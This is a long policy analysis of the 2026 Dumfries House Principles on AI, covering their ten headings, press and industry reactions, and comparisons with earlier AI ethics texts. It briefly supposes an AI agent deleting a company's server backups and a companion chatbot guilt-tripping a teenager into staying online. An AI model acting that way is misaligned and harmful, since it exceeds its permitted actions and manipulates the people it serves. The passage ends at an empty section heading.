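The King warned the executives of "existential dangers", according to CNA's *King Charles warns AI leaders of 'existential dangers'* (2026). The News International's *Palace releases King Charles message as monarch warns AI leaders* (2026) described the danger as AI falling into the wrong hands. The King also told the guests that AI must stay under human control, according to Euronews' *King Charles says AI must be kept under human control* (2026). These are different problems. A terrorist who uses a model to design a weapon has control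 of it, so giving the terrorist an off switch protects nobody. Checking customers' identities won't help if a system acts against the wishes of its own developer.

The King spoke most directly about control when he asked, "Surely we need sufficient means of control before it is all too late?" KBY Technologies quotes the remark from AI Weekly without giving a date. He probably made it at Dumfries House, because *King Charles III holds court with AI’s biggest players* (Gioino, 2026) reports that he gave the same warning there.

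King Charles also spoke of people "anxiously" seeking reassurance about AI, according to IBTimes UK's *King Charles Meets AI Leaders, Saying Humanity Is 'Anxiously' Seeking Reassurance* (2026). Reassuring people about AI is a separate aim from controlling it. Ditchley says the principles are meant to build trust in AI, but a well-written text could build trust without making any system safer.

The King connected AI to "harmony", his long-held idea that people are part of nature and that modern society should be in balance with it. According to ABC News, he told the guests that innovators should keep in mind "the wider systems upon which we all depend". For AI, those systems would include the rivers and power grids that supply data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. A company that applied the idea would consider how much water and electricity a new model needs as well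 as how well it performs.

Some of this thinking seems to have reached the final text, where one of the ten headings mentions the environment alongside human beings. The King's influence is a plausible explanation, but local opposition to data centres would have given the participants a reason to include the environment anyway.

### The confidential talks and the reception

Ditchley describes its own role as modest, saying that the principles "evolved" through confidential discussions it facilitated after September. But LaCasse and Thesis9 both credit the foundation with writing the text. If Ditchley's staff wrote it and the companies only commented, a company could later disown an awkward sentence more easily than if its own people had proposed it. Nobody has published drafts or minutes that would show who wrote the text.

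AI has been part of the foundation's programme for a decade, and it held its preparatory meeting for the 2023 Bletchley summit with "Berkeley University", Chinese participants and leading AI researchers. Its announcement of the Dumfries House Principles doesn't name any Chinese contributors, or Meta or xAI, although both companies signed the White House accord in September. But the list of companies ends with "other major technology companies", so Meta, xAI or Chinese companies may have taken part.

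Confidential talks let people make concessions without embarrassing their employers, but they also make the result harder to interpret. LaCasse reported that the King acknowledged "robust debate, and on occasion, disagreement" and praised the participants' willingness to listen to one another. The King did not say what they had disagreed about, so outsiders can't tell whether a heading is vague because the participants were content with a general statement or because they could not agree on anything more precise. If they could not agree, companies are likely to interpret the heading differently once it affects a product.

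Andy Burnham attended the Buckingham Palace reception on 4 December, four days after naming his separate plan for a Manchester Compact. The King said the issue had become "even more acute" since September and that there was "little time to lose". He told guests that "the decisions will remain ours; the consequences will remain ours" (The Straits Times). This is hard to dispute as a statement of responsibility but less certain as a prediction, since he had warned in September that people might lose control.

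According to Thesis9, he said the principles were not the final word on such a fast-moving subject and never could be. James Arroyo, Ditchley's director, called them "the beginning not the end of the AI story". Ditchley promises to keep supporting international work on AI with its partners, but its announcement gives no date or procedure for revising the principles. The organisers of the Asilomar principles also presented their text as a start, and have hardly changed it since.

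### The ten headings

Thesis9 lists all ten headings in order. *King Charles Releases his "Dumfries House Principles" for Artificial Intelligence* (Worrall, 2026), a hostile post on a climate-sceptic blog, gives the third and eighth headings the same numbers as Thesis9 does.

Ditchley's announcement summarises most of the headings and links to the full document. The practical implications in the table come from press accounts of that document. Thesis9 takes its details from Politico. Faisal, who writes for a small technology site, describes a five-page text. KBY Technologies wrote that it could not open the original and had relied on other outlets. These accounts mostly paraphrase the document, so its exact wording may be stricter or looser than theirs.

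| | Heading | Practical implications reported under it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "AI is an essential engine of human progress" | None reported |
| 2 | "Prudence at the frontier is common sense" | None reported |
| 3 | "AI must serve human beings and the environment" | None reported |
| 4 | "Power carries responsibility and should not be unaccountable" | Nobody should gain unchecked power through AI |
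| 5 | "Human accountability must hold where stakes are ultimate" | Humans make certain decisions; people can appeal to a human in others |
| 6 | "The principles apply to the physical world as well as the digital" | Robots and self-driving cars are covered |
| 7 | "AI should be safe, honest, and transparent by design" | None reported |
| 8 | "The benefits of AI and its burdens should be shared fairly" | Burdens include the use of energy, water and land |
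| 9 | "AI can and should expand opportunities for fulfilling work that contributes to human dignity" | Good jobs; protection for entry-level roles |
| 10 | "AI can and should expand the benefits of education" for young and disadvantaged people | Wider access, especially for poorer young people |

Press accounts also mention existential risks, the manipulation of children and vulnerable adults, and local opposition to data centres, but do not clearly tie these points to a heading. The text covers ten principles in five pages, or about half a page each, which is enough for a few specific points but not for a testing procedure.

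Of the ten headings, only the third and fifth contain the word "must". Five others use "should", and the remaining three describe how things are. None names a developer, employer or government as the party that has to act, so a lot depends on whether the practical implications name one.

KBY Technologies found only nine themes in the press reports and declined to guess the tenth. It probably merged the fifth and sixth headings into a single theme about human accountability in the physical and digital worlds.

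### Progress, prudence and power

The first heading is a claim about AI, so nobody can comply with it or breach it. It still favours one side in some arguments. A company that opposes a pause in AI development could point out that the participants called AI "essential" to progress, while a supporter of the pause could cite the second heading, on prudence. The headings contain no rule for which should prevail.

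The passage on existential risks probably belongs under prudence. ABC News reports that developers must address the unintended consequences of AI, including "potential existential risks". "Unintended" fits a system that escapes its developer's control better than it fits deliberate misuse by someone else. McElroy's (2026) headline is *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology*, but the accounts of the text describe no practical implication about keeping dangerous models away from criminals or hostile states. The full document may well contain one.

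The fourth heading is about power. Faisal's version, that no person, company or country should gain unchecked power through AI, is stronger and clearer than the heading's "should not be unaccountable". It would apply to a government that uses AI to watch all its citizens and to a company whose models become so capable that no competitor or regulator can restrain it. Faisal notes that the companies in the talks build most of the leading models and the chips that run them, so the participants include some of those most likely to gain such power.

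A useful check on a company would have to come from people who could lose by its success, such as its customers, or from a body acting for them, such as a competition authority. A chief executive could argue that answering to a board and shareholders is already accountability, but shareholders may be pleased if the company gains power over everyone else.

### Decisions that stay with people

The fifth heading has the most specific practical implications. Faisal reports that under it, only a human may decide to kill or convict someone, or to refuse them care or freedom. Thesis9 reports a right to appeal the most consequential decisions on health, justice, education and security.

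A right of appeal lets a machine decide first and a person correct it later, whereas keeping the decision with a human means the machine can only advise. An appeal can't help someone an AI-controlled weapon has killed, so a human has to make that kind of decision from the start. An appeal makes more sense for a university place, because an admissions officer can still overturn a bad rejection before term begins.

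Both rules apply to healthcare. Suppose an insurer's software refuses to pay for an operation, and a doctor employed by the insurer reviews the case if the patient complains. This would satisfy the right of appeal but would probably breach the stricter rule in Faisal's account, because the software denied the care and many patients never complain.

Insurers could get round the stricter rule by having a doctor approve the software's refusals, one every few seconds. The software would then still be making the decisions in practice, even though a doctor formally made each one. To prevent this, a hospital or regulator that adopted the principle would need to add its own requirements, such as a minimum time for each review and a record of how often reviewers disagree with the software.

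The heading is about accountability rather than control, and it applies only "where" the stakes are ultimate. Some reports make it sound broader. ABC News writes that humans must always be in control of the technology because the "stakes are ultimate". Someone is accountable if they have to answer for what a system does, even if they could not have stopped it. An airline, for example, can be accountable for a crash its pilots could not have prevented. Accountability gives a company a reason to keep control of its systems, but it cannot replace control if the harm is catastrophic, because there may be nobody left to compensate.

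The sixth heading extends the others to the physical world, and Faisal gives robots and self-driving cars as examples. Unlike a chatbot user, who can ignore bad advice, a pedestrian has no chance to review a car's decision not to brake. Under this heading, a manufacturer can't argue that the principles are only about software. Read together with the rule on decisions to kill, it would also rule out drones that choose and attack human targets by themselves.

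### Honesty and manipulation

The seventh heading covers safety, honesty and transparency. "By design" means that developers should build these qualities in from the start instead of adding them after complaints. Honesty and transparency are easy to confuse. A chatbot that admits to being a machine when asked is honest in that respect, even if its developer keeps its training methods secret. A developer can also publish a detailed account of a model that frequently makes things up.

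The passage on manipulation, which Thesis9 mentions alongside the right of appeal, says that children and vulnerable adults need particular protection from manipulation by AI. For example, a companion chatbot might tell a lonely teenager that it will be hurt if they log off. This uses the teenager's guilt to keep them online without giving any reason why staying would be good for them.

To give children special protection, a company has to know which users are children. It could ask for identity documents, which creates a privacy problem for everyone, or estimate ages from how people write, though the estimates will sometimes be wrong. Vulnerable adults are even harder to identify, because a person who is normally hard to manipulate may become vulnerable after a bereavement. The simplest solution would be to protect all users from manipulation, but companies that earn money from the time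 people spend with a product would have the most to lose.

### Data centres and fair shares

The third heading gives people and the environment equal prominence, and the eighth is about how AI's benefits and costs are shared. Both are relevant to data centres. A city's residents may use AI every day while people in a village many miles away live beside the data centres and share their water supply with them. Faisal reports that the costs to be shared fairly include AI's use of energy, water and land.

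"Fairly" in the heading could mean several things in such a case. The developer could pay for the new power lines so that households don't pay for them through their bills, or it could give the village a share of the revenue. It could also argue that the village has already had its share because it benefits from AI like everyone else.

The more specific passage on data centres is about consultation. According to Thesis9, it acknowledges the growing local backlash and warns developers that a project may prove unsustainable, "environmentally or politically", if they fail to involve the local community or harm the environment. This is more a warning than a duty, and it appeals to the developer's own interest, since angry residents can delay a project in the planning system for years. A developer that held two public meetings and then built exactly what it had planned could say it had engaged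 with the community. Residents would be in a much stronger position if they could refuse the project.

Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, read the text as having a firmer environmental aim. He said in Ditchley's announcement that, as the principles outline, it is vital to develop AI without damaging the environment. Taken literally, that would be very hard to meet, because every data centre uses land and power.

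### Work and education

Faisal reports that, under the ninth heading, AI should create good jobs and protect the entry-level roles in which young people start. Entry-level work is at risk because it often consists of simpler tasks, which AI can take over first. Junior lawyers, for instance, have traditionally learned their trade partly by reading many documents.

A law firm that gives this reading to AI saves money now but will have fewer experienced lawyers to promote in ten years. It may hope to hire them from rivals that kept training juniors. If every firm reasons like this, few will train the experienced staff they all need. A shared norm could help, since each firm would be more willing to pay for training if it expected the others to do the same.

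The companies named as contributors make AI, but other employers make most of the decisions about hiring juniors. OpenAI could protect its own entry-level jobs and still sell software that removes thousands elsewhere. It could design products that help beginners learn instead of replacing them, but its customers would decide whether to buy those products.

The tenth heading is about education for "the young and the disadvantaged". Faisal's account stresses poorer young people, but the heading could also include an adult who left school early. The heading combines the factual claim that AI can widen the benefits of education with the aim that it should. Free access to an AI tutor would help, but students without a quiet room or a good internet connection would still get less from it than their classmates.

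### What the text leaves open

Ditchley says the principles do not prescribe a regulatory system. According to KBY Technologies, the Royal Academy of Engineering describes them as complementing, not replacing, existing work by companies, universities, civil society and governments. The principles therefore do not prevent a participant from supporting or opposing a particular law.

Ditchley also says the principles cannot resolve every philosophical question, such as AI's "ultimate form" and what it could mean for people's sense of self if humans are no longer the only source of advanced intelligence. The first presumably includes whether AI will remain a tool or become something that acts for itself and perhaps has experiences of its own. At the launch, Hassabis said that people should build AI as a tool for science and human progress, not as a "fully autonomous, or conscious entity".

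It was reasonable to leave out the question of AI consciousness, because the participants could agree on a right of appeal without first agreeing on what consciousness is. But the third heading, that AI must serve human beings, already assumes part of an answer to that question. The heading is uncontroversial if AI is a tool, but if future systems turned out to be conscious, people would have to ask whether it was right to make them serve.

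### Whether any company signed

No company appears to have signed the Dumfries House Principles, though some reports suggest otherwise. LaCasse refers to a "signing" and "signatories", citing the BBC, whose headline said that tech giants "agree to 10 rules". Thesis9 says that companies have "put their names to" the text. None of these reports describes a signature or names anyone who signed for a company.

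Ditchley's announcement is better evidence because the foundation ran the talks and would have had good reason to advertise signatures, yet it mentions only participants and contributors. According to D'Cruz, the King's Foundation also thanks those who attended and contributed, without mentioning signatories. An announcement could omit them, but Faisal, who describes the document itself, also reports that it has no list of signatories.

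Faisal nevertheless writes that the principles "were agreed with people from" the companies. This can be true even if the companies never adopted the text, because an employee can agree to wording in a confidential discussion without having the authority to commit the employer. AI Weekly quoted royal sources who described the companies' involvement as "voluntary support", which is consistent with this.

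Because George Osborne welcomed the principles on OpenAI's behalf, a critic could quote him and fairly ask the company to explain any later conduct that went against them. The announcement contains no such statement from Microsoft or Amazon and mentions only that people from both took part.

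## December 2026: how the press, companies, researchers and critics responded

Press reports in the first two days described the Dumfries House Principles as a defence against existential risks, a human-centred framework, a push against misuse and a new Magna Carta. Most of the people quoted were favourable, but this early praise is weak evidence of wider approval, because several of them were connected to the project and the Ditchley Foundation had chosen two of the comments for its own announcement.

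The record covers only 4 to 6 December 2026, which is too short a period to establish where unions, campaign groups or AI safety organisations stand. If an early report does not quote them, that does not show that they approve, object or have nothing to say.

### How the press described the text

The Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, gave the most alarming description. ABC News published AP's story under a headline about principles "to head off 'existential risks' of AI". BNN Bloomberg in Canada and Broadband Breakfast, an American trade site, used the same headline within hours, so all three headlines reflect one agency's reading.

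AP's headline presents dealing with existential risk as the purpose of the whole document. In the text, "potential existential risks" are one example of the unintended consequences of AI that developers must address. None of the ten headings mentions existential risk, and neither does Ditchley's announcement. The headings on work, education and fair shares would make sense even if nobody thought AI could threaten human survival.

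AP's sentence about humans always being in control replaced accountability with control and turned a condition in the heading, "where stakes are ultimate", into a reason. The heading requires no special arrangements for a spam filter, because little depends on it, but AP's version would require somebody to be in control of the filter too.

The idea of control had some basis. George Osborne of OpenAI used the words "always in control" in Ditchley's announcement, and the King had talked about control in September, when *We will not lose control of our destiny* (Stan, 2026) used his words as its headline. The full document may also mention control below the headings. But AP also made other parts of the text stricter. It reported that AI "must" be safe, honest and transparent by design, where the heading has "should", and it made the same change to the heading on fulfilling work. A reader could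 easily conclude that the companies had accepted firmer duties than they had.

Reuters stayed closer to the principles' wording. Its story, in The Straits Times, describes humans as keeping responsibility for the decisions with the greatest consequences, which preserves both the accountability and its limit to those decisions. It also quotes the King's view that technological progress and human values "are not opposing forces", an optimistic point that AP's headline leaves out.

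Reuters' headline used Ditchley's own term, "human-centred", so it was accurate partly because it adopted the publisher's description. The term gives little idea that the third heading puts the environment alongside human beings. The King's Foundation included the environment by calling the approach "human-centred and environmentally conscious". According to D'Cruz, the foundation also thinks the principles recognise the importance of drawing on "the wisdom of the natural world" and on the knowledge of different communities and cultures. None of the ten headings matches that idea, which may come from the full document or reflect the foundation's own interests.

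The Pakistani newspaper The News International repeated Reuters' opening in *King Charles and tech giants unite on AI principles* (2026), which it filed under "Royals". The word "unite" is misleading, since no company appears to have signed the text and the King acknowledged disagreement during the drafting.

McElroy's headline in The National, a newspaper in the United Arab Emirates, is about "misuse", a danger that accounts of the text hardly cover. The summary line describes a search for a future AI "product" that best serves human dignity. Ditchley says that serving human dignity was an aim of the September meeting, but neither its announcement nor the principles' headings propose a product.

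Thesis9 reports that the principles were all over Saturday's front pages as the King's "Machina Carta". It credits the name to The Times, since the document does not contain it. *Machina* is Latin for machine, and the name is a pun on Magna Carta, the 1215 charter in which King John of England accepted limits on royal power. Thesis9 interprets the name as expressing a hope among supporters that the public will be able to use the principles to hold AI's makers to account.

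The comparison with Magna Carta describes the text poorly. The barons forced Magna Carta on King John, and one clause allowed 25 of them to seize his castles if he broke the agreement. In 2026 the powerful parties helped write the limits on themselves, and nobody can seize a company's property if it ignores them.

Supporters could still take some encouragement from the later history of Magna Carta. The pope annulled it in 1215 after about ten weeks, but later kings reissued it without the clause about the castles, and lawyers and parliaments quoted it for centuries. A text can become important long after its writers have lost control of it, but most do not, and Magna Carta had the advantage of becoming law.

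By Saturday afternoon, the label had already taken on a different meaning. A Greek news report in *Βρετανία* (Κομνηνού, 2026) describes "Machina Carta" as the provisional name of a future charter, intended to be based on the ten principles. Ditchley has announced no such charter. The report opens by saying that a framework will keep humans in control of AI permanently, but its list of the ten principles contains no such guarantee. The list translates the fifth heading fairly, as final human responsibility for decisions with extremely serious consequences.

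The technology press was calmer. At The Next Web, Constantin summarised the headings plainly and kept the condition that humans stay accountable where the stakes are highest, but made the text sound a little more definite about whom it addresses by changing Ditchley's "our choices" to the choices of companies and governments. Thesis9 focused mainly on whether the rules are legally binding, and answered "No" in the first word of its article after posing the question in the headline.

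On the climate-sceptic blog Watts Up With That?, Worrall summarises the principles in one line that accurately quotes two of their headings, the third on human beings and the environment and the eighth on sharing benefits and burdens fairly. The line leaves out the first heading, which calls AI an essential engine of human progress, and does not mention that the text covers safety.

### Responses from the companies

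Demis Hassabis called the principles an "important initiative" and valued them for looking beyond regulation. Reuters gives his title as founder and chairman of Google DeepMind, while a photo caption in The National calls him chief executive of Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company he founded under Google's parent, Alphabet. The two titles are compatible, but the DeepMind one is more relevant here.

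Hassabis called for much more than the headings contain. He said the risks were "real and serious", that people needed time to get the science right, and that the time available was shrinking. He also said safety and security research needs "an order of magnitude more resources and talent", roughly ten times as much (ABC News).

According to Stan, he had said at the September meeting that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, was a few years away. If he is right about both the timing and the need for more researchers, most of the extra researchers would have to come from other work, including making models more capable, because a doctorate takes about as long as the time he thinks is left. Google DeepMind employs many people who do that work and could start by moving some of them.

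His request is more specific than "prudence at the frontier", but it binds nobody, and he did not say who should provide the money and staff, or by when. If he had promised that Google DeepMind would spend ten times as much on safety research by the end of 2027, outsiders could have asked for the accounts.

Osborne, a former British finance minister, commented in the Ditchley Foundation's announcement as managing director and head of OpenAI for Countries, which handles OpenAI's work with national governments. He says AI could speed up scientific and medical discoveries, help economies grow and strengthen national security. He adds that developers are responsible for ensuring that "safety sets the pace of progress".

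Taken literally, this is a stronger standard than any of the ten headings. A developer can be prudent and still release models quickly, but if safety sets the pace, it has to slow down whenever its safety work falls behind. OpenAI has supported a slowdown only if its main rivals stop too. Osborne did not mention that condition, so it is unclear whether it still applies. His job also gives him a reason to sound reassuring, because governments are unlikely to work with a developer they do not trust.

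People from Nvidia, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon took part in the talks, but neither Reuters nor Ditchley quotes anyone from these companies. They may have commented elsewhere. Taking part shows that the companies were interested in the subject, but not how much of the text they agree with.

### Engineers and academics

Sir John Lazar of the Royal Academy of Engineering welcomed the principles and treated them as a starting point for work by engineers. He said this means making clear who is accountable, but also testing and verifying systems, monitoring them as they change and being "equipped to intervene when things go wrong".

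At a hospital that uses AI to read scans, for example, engineers would check the system on scans from the hospital's own machines before anyone relied on it, and again after each update. If it began to miss tumours, staff would need a way to switch it off and enough radiologists to read the scans themselves. A hospital that had let its radiologists go might have to keep using the faulty system.

Lazar's list is more useful to a practitioner than most of the headings, because an inspector could ask to see the test results and the plan for a failure. Lazar also said that the Academy had published a guide to sustainable AI adoption that week. The guide could help organisations apply the environmental heading, but the Academy presumably started it well before the principles came out, so it does not count as an effect of them.

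Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, called the principles a "timely" step. ABC News quotes only that word, which praises the timing but gives little indication of what he thinks of the contents.

Andrew Rogoyski of the Surrey Institute for People-Centred AI told AP that part of the King's pull came from royal glamour. He spoke before Ditchley released the text, and his remarks were about the gathering, so they are not evidence that he supports or opposes the ten principles.

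### Stuart Russell's reservations

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who also signed the Asilomar principles, heads the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. According to Thesis9's account of his remarks to the BBC, he welcomed the Dumfries House text but had reservations about the companies' behaviour. He argued that recent cyber-attacks, and warnings that AI could soon undermine the encryption that protects online data, show that companies cannot keep acting as though they alone decide what happens.

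Encryption is a good example for this argument because it protects almost everyone's bank transfers, medical records and private messages, including those of people who have never used a chatbot. If a developer releases a model that helps criminals break it, most of the victims will have had no contact with the developer and no say in the release. Customers can stop buying a product they dislike, but that does not protect people who never bought it.

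Russell also criticised governments, saying they have been courting AI companies with incentives while those companies warn that their own products are dangerous. A minister trying to persuade a developer to build a data centre has a reason not to threaten it with strict rules, since it could build in another country. Voluntary principles do not reduce this competition for investment.

Like Russell, Hassabis thinks the risks are serious, and Thesis9 reports him as saying that the principles start to address questions that technologists cannot settle alone. The two differ in emphasis. Hassabis praised the text for going beyond regulation to people's values, while Russell's argument leads back to the question of who can stop a company that makes a bad decision, which a statement of values cannot answer by itself.

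### Objections and replies

Nobody can enforce the principles, and AI companies have made many similar pledges before. Thesis9 notes that critics have consistently argued that such pledges cannot replace enforceable rules. Ditchley says it did not aim to design a regulatory system. That is a fair reply to people who criticize the principles as a poor regulatory system, but it does not address the view that enforceable rules are overdue.

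The King seems to share some of the impatience. At the reception he called for "more rapid and practical implementation of these principles", and Κομνηνού reports that he hoped they would help people move from declarations to action. He did not say in these remarks who should implement them.

Defenders can also point to informal enforcement by campaigners and journalists, but how well this works depends on whether outsiders can see the failure. A patient who cannot find a human to appeal to will notice, and a parent may notice a chatbot pleading with their child to stay online. If a developer cuts a month from its internal safety tests, however, the public may hear about it only after something has gone wrong. Informal enforcement is therefore likely to work worst for the frontier risks that worry Hassabis most.

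Binding rules would take time, so voluntary principles could be useful until they arrive. Andy Burnham has warned that waiting for the G20 summit in November 2027 would be too slow, according to Politico reporting cited by Thesis9. But that urgency is also a reason to legislate sooner, so it doesn't clearly favour either side.

Company authorship is a separate problem because the companies had a reason to keep the text mild. Ditchley answers that people from government, universities, civil society and philanthropy also contributed, but its announcement names six companies and no civil society groups, so outsiders cannot tell who spoke for the public or how many people did.

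The September meeting may have leaned towards industry. The Next Web reported beforehand that the King was inviting about 30 senior figures from the AI industry (*King Charles to host Huang and Hassabis at private AI summit*). The King's Foundation says that civil society and government also sent people, but it doesn't say how many.

The contents of the Dumfries House Principles are a better defence against the charge of self-interest than the guest list. A group that cared only about its members' commercial interests would have had little reason to include a heading against unaccountable power. But the most specific duty in the press accounts, to let people appeal to a human being, would fall mainly on the hospitals, courts and universities that use AI, so developers could easily support it. The passages on manipulation and data centres would place a heavier burden on developers.

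The confidential drafting makes it harder to judge the companies' influence. Privacy made it easier for rival executives to speak frankly, and The Next Web also describes Britain's formal AI channels as faltering at the time, which made an informal meeting more attractive. These are decent reasons for holding the talks in private, but much weaker ones for saying so little afterwards.

Many British institutions hold private meetings under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. Ditchley could publish a summary of the main disagreements on similar terms, if the participants agreed. Readers would then know which headings everyone supported and which were compromises, and no executive would have to defend a remark to shareholders.

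The King's part in the September meeting shows how much outsiders depend on what the organisers choose to release. Beforehand, a royal official said the King would not offer his own views, The Next Web reported. The King then warned the guests about "existential dangers". His warning became public, but only a few of the company leaders' remarks did, such as Hassabis's forecast.

Critics also find the text vague. Thesis9 writes that few people would disagree with most of the headings, though the practical implications make some of them more precise. Ditchley defends the principles on other grounds, saying they should help people "ask the right questions" when AI creates a new dilemma.

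This point has some merit. Suppose a council is considering software that decides which families social workers should visit first. The fifth heading would prompt officials to ask whether the stakes are high enough that a person should make that decision. It would not give them the answer, and two councils could reach opposite conclusions in good faith. But some organisations buy such software without asking the question, and a short list of questions could help them more than a long regulation their staff have not read.

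The press coverage is a rough test of how clear the text is. Different reporters presented it as mainly about existential risk, human responsibility or misuse. This is only weak evidence that the text is unclear, because editors choose headlines to interest their readers and had ten principles to choose from. The confusion between accountability and control is more worrying, because they require different things of a developer. AP read the heading as stricter than it is, and a company under pressure would have good reason to read it as less strict.

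Other people may think the principles ask for too much. Someone who wants AI to develop quickly could object that the third heading gives opponents of data centres a respectable phrase to quote, and that they might use it to stop a project that would have helped many more people than it inconvenienced. The same person could worry that "shared fairly", in the eighth heading, might later be used to argue for a special tax on AI companies.

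Defenders have reasonable answers to both. The third heading puts human beings alongside the environment, so supporters of a useful data centre can quote it too. The passage on local opposition is partly advice to builders. On fairness, the burdens that press accounts mention are energy, water and land. Someone who opposes redistribution can still think a data centre's owner should pay for what the centre uses.

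Some people will probably distrust the principles because of the King's involvement. ABC News links the initiative to his long campaign to protect the environment, and readers who dislike that campaign may dislike the principles for the same reason. That dislike is a poor basis for judging the principles, because facts such as how much water a data centre uses do not depend on who hosted the meeting.

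The worry about how the principles might be used later is harder to dismiss. They give nobody the power to refuse planning permission or collect a tax, but officials borrow phrases from texts like this one. A planning inspector could quote the third heading against a data centre, and a patient could quote the fifth to a hospital that has no human to hear an appeal.

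## The ten principles compared with the earlier texts, point by point

The Asilomar principles, the OECD principles, the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul commitments already address many of the same issues as the Dumfries House Principles. For a planning inspector or patient who wants a phrase to quote, the new text is therefore most useful where it is wider, stricter or more specific than the earlier ones. Press accounts give only some of its practical implications, so an apparent omission from the principles may be a gap in the reporting.

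### Authors, addressees and enforcement

| | Who wrote it | Whom it addresses | How specific it is | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar (2017) | A nonprofit and the people it invited to a conference | Mostly nobody in particular; development teams on racing | Broad | Nobody | Embarrassment for individual signatories |
| OECD (2019, revised 2024) | Experts from several sectors, then governments | Everyone with an active role in AI, and governments | Broad, with a precise definition and some duties to inform people | An OECD committee reviews progress overall | Political embarrassment |
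| Bletchley (2023) | Governments | Governments and frontier developers | Broad | Nobody | Political embarrassment |
| Seoul (2024) | Two governments and the companies | 16 named companies at first, later 20 | Specific about publishing a safety framework; companies set their own thresholds | Anyone can check publication; companies judge the rest | Bad publicity |
| Dumfries House (2026) | A charity and participants in confidential talks | An undefined "we" | Broad headings with a few specific implications | Nobody | Bad publicity |

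The Dumfries House Principles most resemble the Asilomar principles. In both cases an organisation invited people with a stake in AI and published broad statements, and nobody checks whether they are followed. Thousands of people signed the Asilomar text, whereas the Dumfries House text appears to have no signatories. But most of the Asilomar signatures were personal, while George Osborne welcomed the new principles on behalf of OpenAI.

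Outsiders know less about how the Dumfries House Principles were drafted than about the drafting of the OECD and Asilomar principles. The OECD published a list of the experts who worked on its principles, and the Future of Life Institute published the Asilomar attendance list and the requirement that each principle have 90% support. The Ditchley Foundation has named six of the companies represented, but it has not explained how the participants decided on the wording.

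The OECD has also kept adding detail to its principles. The OECD (2026) published guidance on due diligence for responsible AI, meaning the checks a company makes to find and reduce the harm it might cause. The Ditchley Foundation could publish similar guidance for the Dumfries House Principles but has not announced any plan to.

Only the Seoul commitments name companies and set a deadline for them to produce a document, so researchers could later count how many had done it. A researcher attempting the same count for the Dumfries House Principles in 2028 would not know whose conduct to examine or, for most of the ten headings, what to look for.

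### How the ten headings fit the usual themes

*The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines*, published in 2019 by Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena, surveyed 84 AI ethics documents and identified eleven values. No value appeared in all 84. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73, followed by justice and fairness in 68. Responsibility and the avoidance of harm each appeared in 60, and privacy in 47. The least common were sustainability in 14, dignity in 13 and solidarity in six.

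The Dumfries House headings include the four most common values in some form but leave out privacy, the fifth. They include the three rarest values too. The environment appears in the third heading and dignity in the ninth. Jobin and colleagues found solidarity mostly in passages about jobs and the sharing of benefits, the subjects of the eighth and ninth headings.

Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center published *Principled Artificial Intelligence* in 2020. They studied 36 prominent documents, including the Asilomar and OECD principles, and sorted 47 principles into eight themes. For each theme, the table gives the Dumfries House headings that fit it and the share of the 36 documents that included it.

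| Theme | Share of the 36 documents | Dumfries House headings |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness and non-discrimination | 100% | 8, in part |
| Privacy | 97% | None |
| Accountability | 97% | 3 (on the environment), 4 and 5 |
| Transparency and explainability | 94% | 7 |
| Safety and security | 81% | 2 and 7 |
| Professional responsibility | 78% | 2 |
| Human control of technology | 69% | 5 |
| Promotion of human values | 69% | 3, 9 and 10 |

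The ten headings therefore cover seven of the eight themes, though some of these placements are a matter of judgement. Fjeld and colleagues put environmental responsibility under accountability, for example, and considering long-term effects under professional responsibility, where prudence fits best. The eighth heading belongs under fairness because that theme includes a just distribution of AI's benefits. But the theme also covers preventing bias, and none of the ten headings mentions discrimination, so a stricter reader would count only six themes.

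The first and sixth headings fall outside the eight themes. The first is a claim about AI's importance to progress, and the sixth only extends the other principles to the physical world. The headings on work and education fit only under human values, the loosest theme. The reported rule against unchecked power also fits poorly, because the accountability theme is mostly about who is responsible for a system's effects and much less about how much power its owner should have.

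Both surveys predate the spread of chatbots, but later lists look similar. Nicholas Kluge Corrêa and colleagues reviewed 200 documents in *Worldwide AI Ethics* in 2023 and again found transparency to be the most common principle. *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, which is about safety-critical systems, names seven principles on which it finds an emerging consensus, based on an assessment rather than a count: transparency, fairness, accountability, explainability, privacy, human oversight and robustness. The Dumfries House headings touch on most of the seven but do not mention privacy or explainability.

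National lists follow the same pattern. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Appendix* of international principles includes a set from New Zealand that mentions privacy, and the values in Brazil's national AI strategy are almost the same as the OECD's.

Leaving out privacy matters less in Europe, where data protection law is binding, than in a country with weak privacy law. Surveys like these also show only how common a principle is, not whether it is common because it is important or because it is easy to accept.

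### Human control and accountability

Of the five texts, only the Dumfries House Principles reportedly list decisions a machine must never make. According to Faisal, these are decisions to kill or convict people, or to deny them care or freedom. Asilomar's principle on human control let people choose which decisions to delegate, without ruling any out, and its principle on autonomous weapons opposed only an arms race. If one army bought such weapons and no rival followed, it would breach the rule Faisal describes but not the Asilomar principle.

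The Dumfries House text seems weaker on control of the systems themselves. Under Asilomar's Principle 10, people should be able to rely on highly autonomous systems to have goals and behaviour that match human values. Since 2024 the OECD has called for ways to override, repair or safely shut down a system that misbehaves. If an AI agent that looks after a company's servers started deleting the backups, engineers who had followed the OECD text would have a way to stop it. The fifth Dumfries House heading would make somebody answer for the loss, but it does not call for a way to shut the agent down.

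The earlier texts also covered accountability for what an AI system does, though Asilomar's version was unusually weak. Principle 9 calls designers and builders "stakeholders in the moral implications" of their systems, with a responsibility to shape those implications. A stakeholder has an interest in a result but does not necessarily have to answer for it. The Dumfries House heading is firmer, since human accountability "must hold". But Principle 9 at least identifies designers and builders, while the new heading could apply to a developer, an employer who uses the system or an employee who operates it.

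The heading on power also has a predecessor in Asilomar's Principle 17, under which the power that comes from controlling highly advanced AI should improve "the social and civic processes" on which society depends, not subvert them. Faisal's version of the Dumfries House principle is wider because it covers any unchecked power that a person, company or country gains through AI. It would apply, for example, to a police force that used ordinary face recognition software to follow every protester in a city. The nearest equivalent in the OECD principles is respect for the rule of law and democratic values. The Seoul commitments have no equivalent.

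### Caution at the frontier

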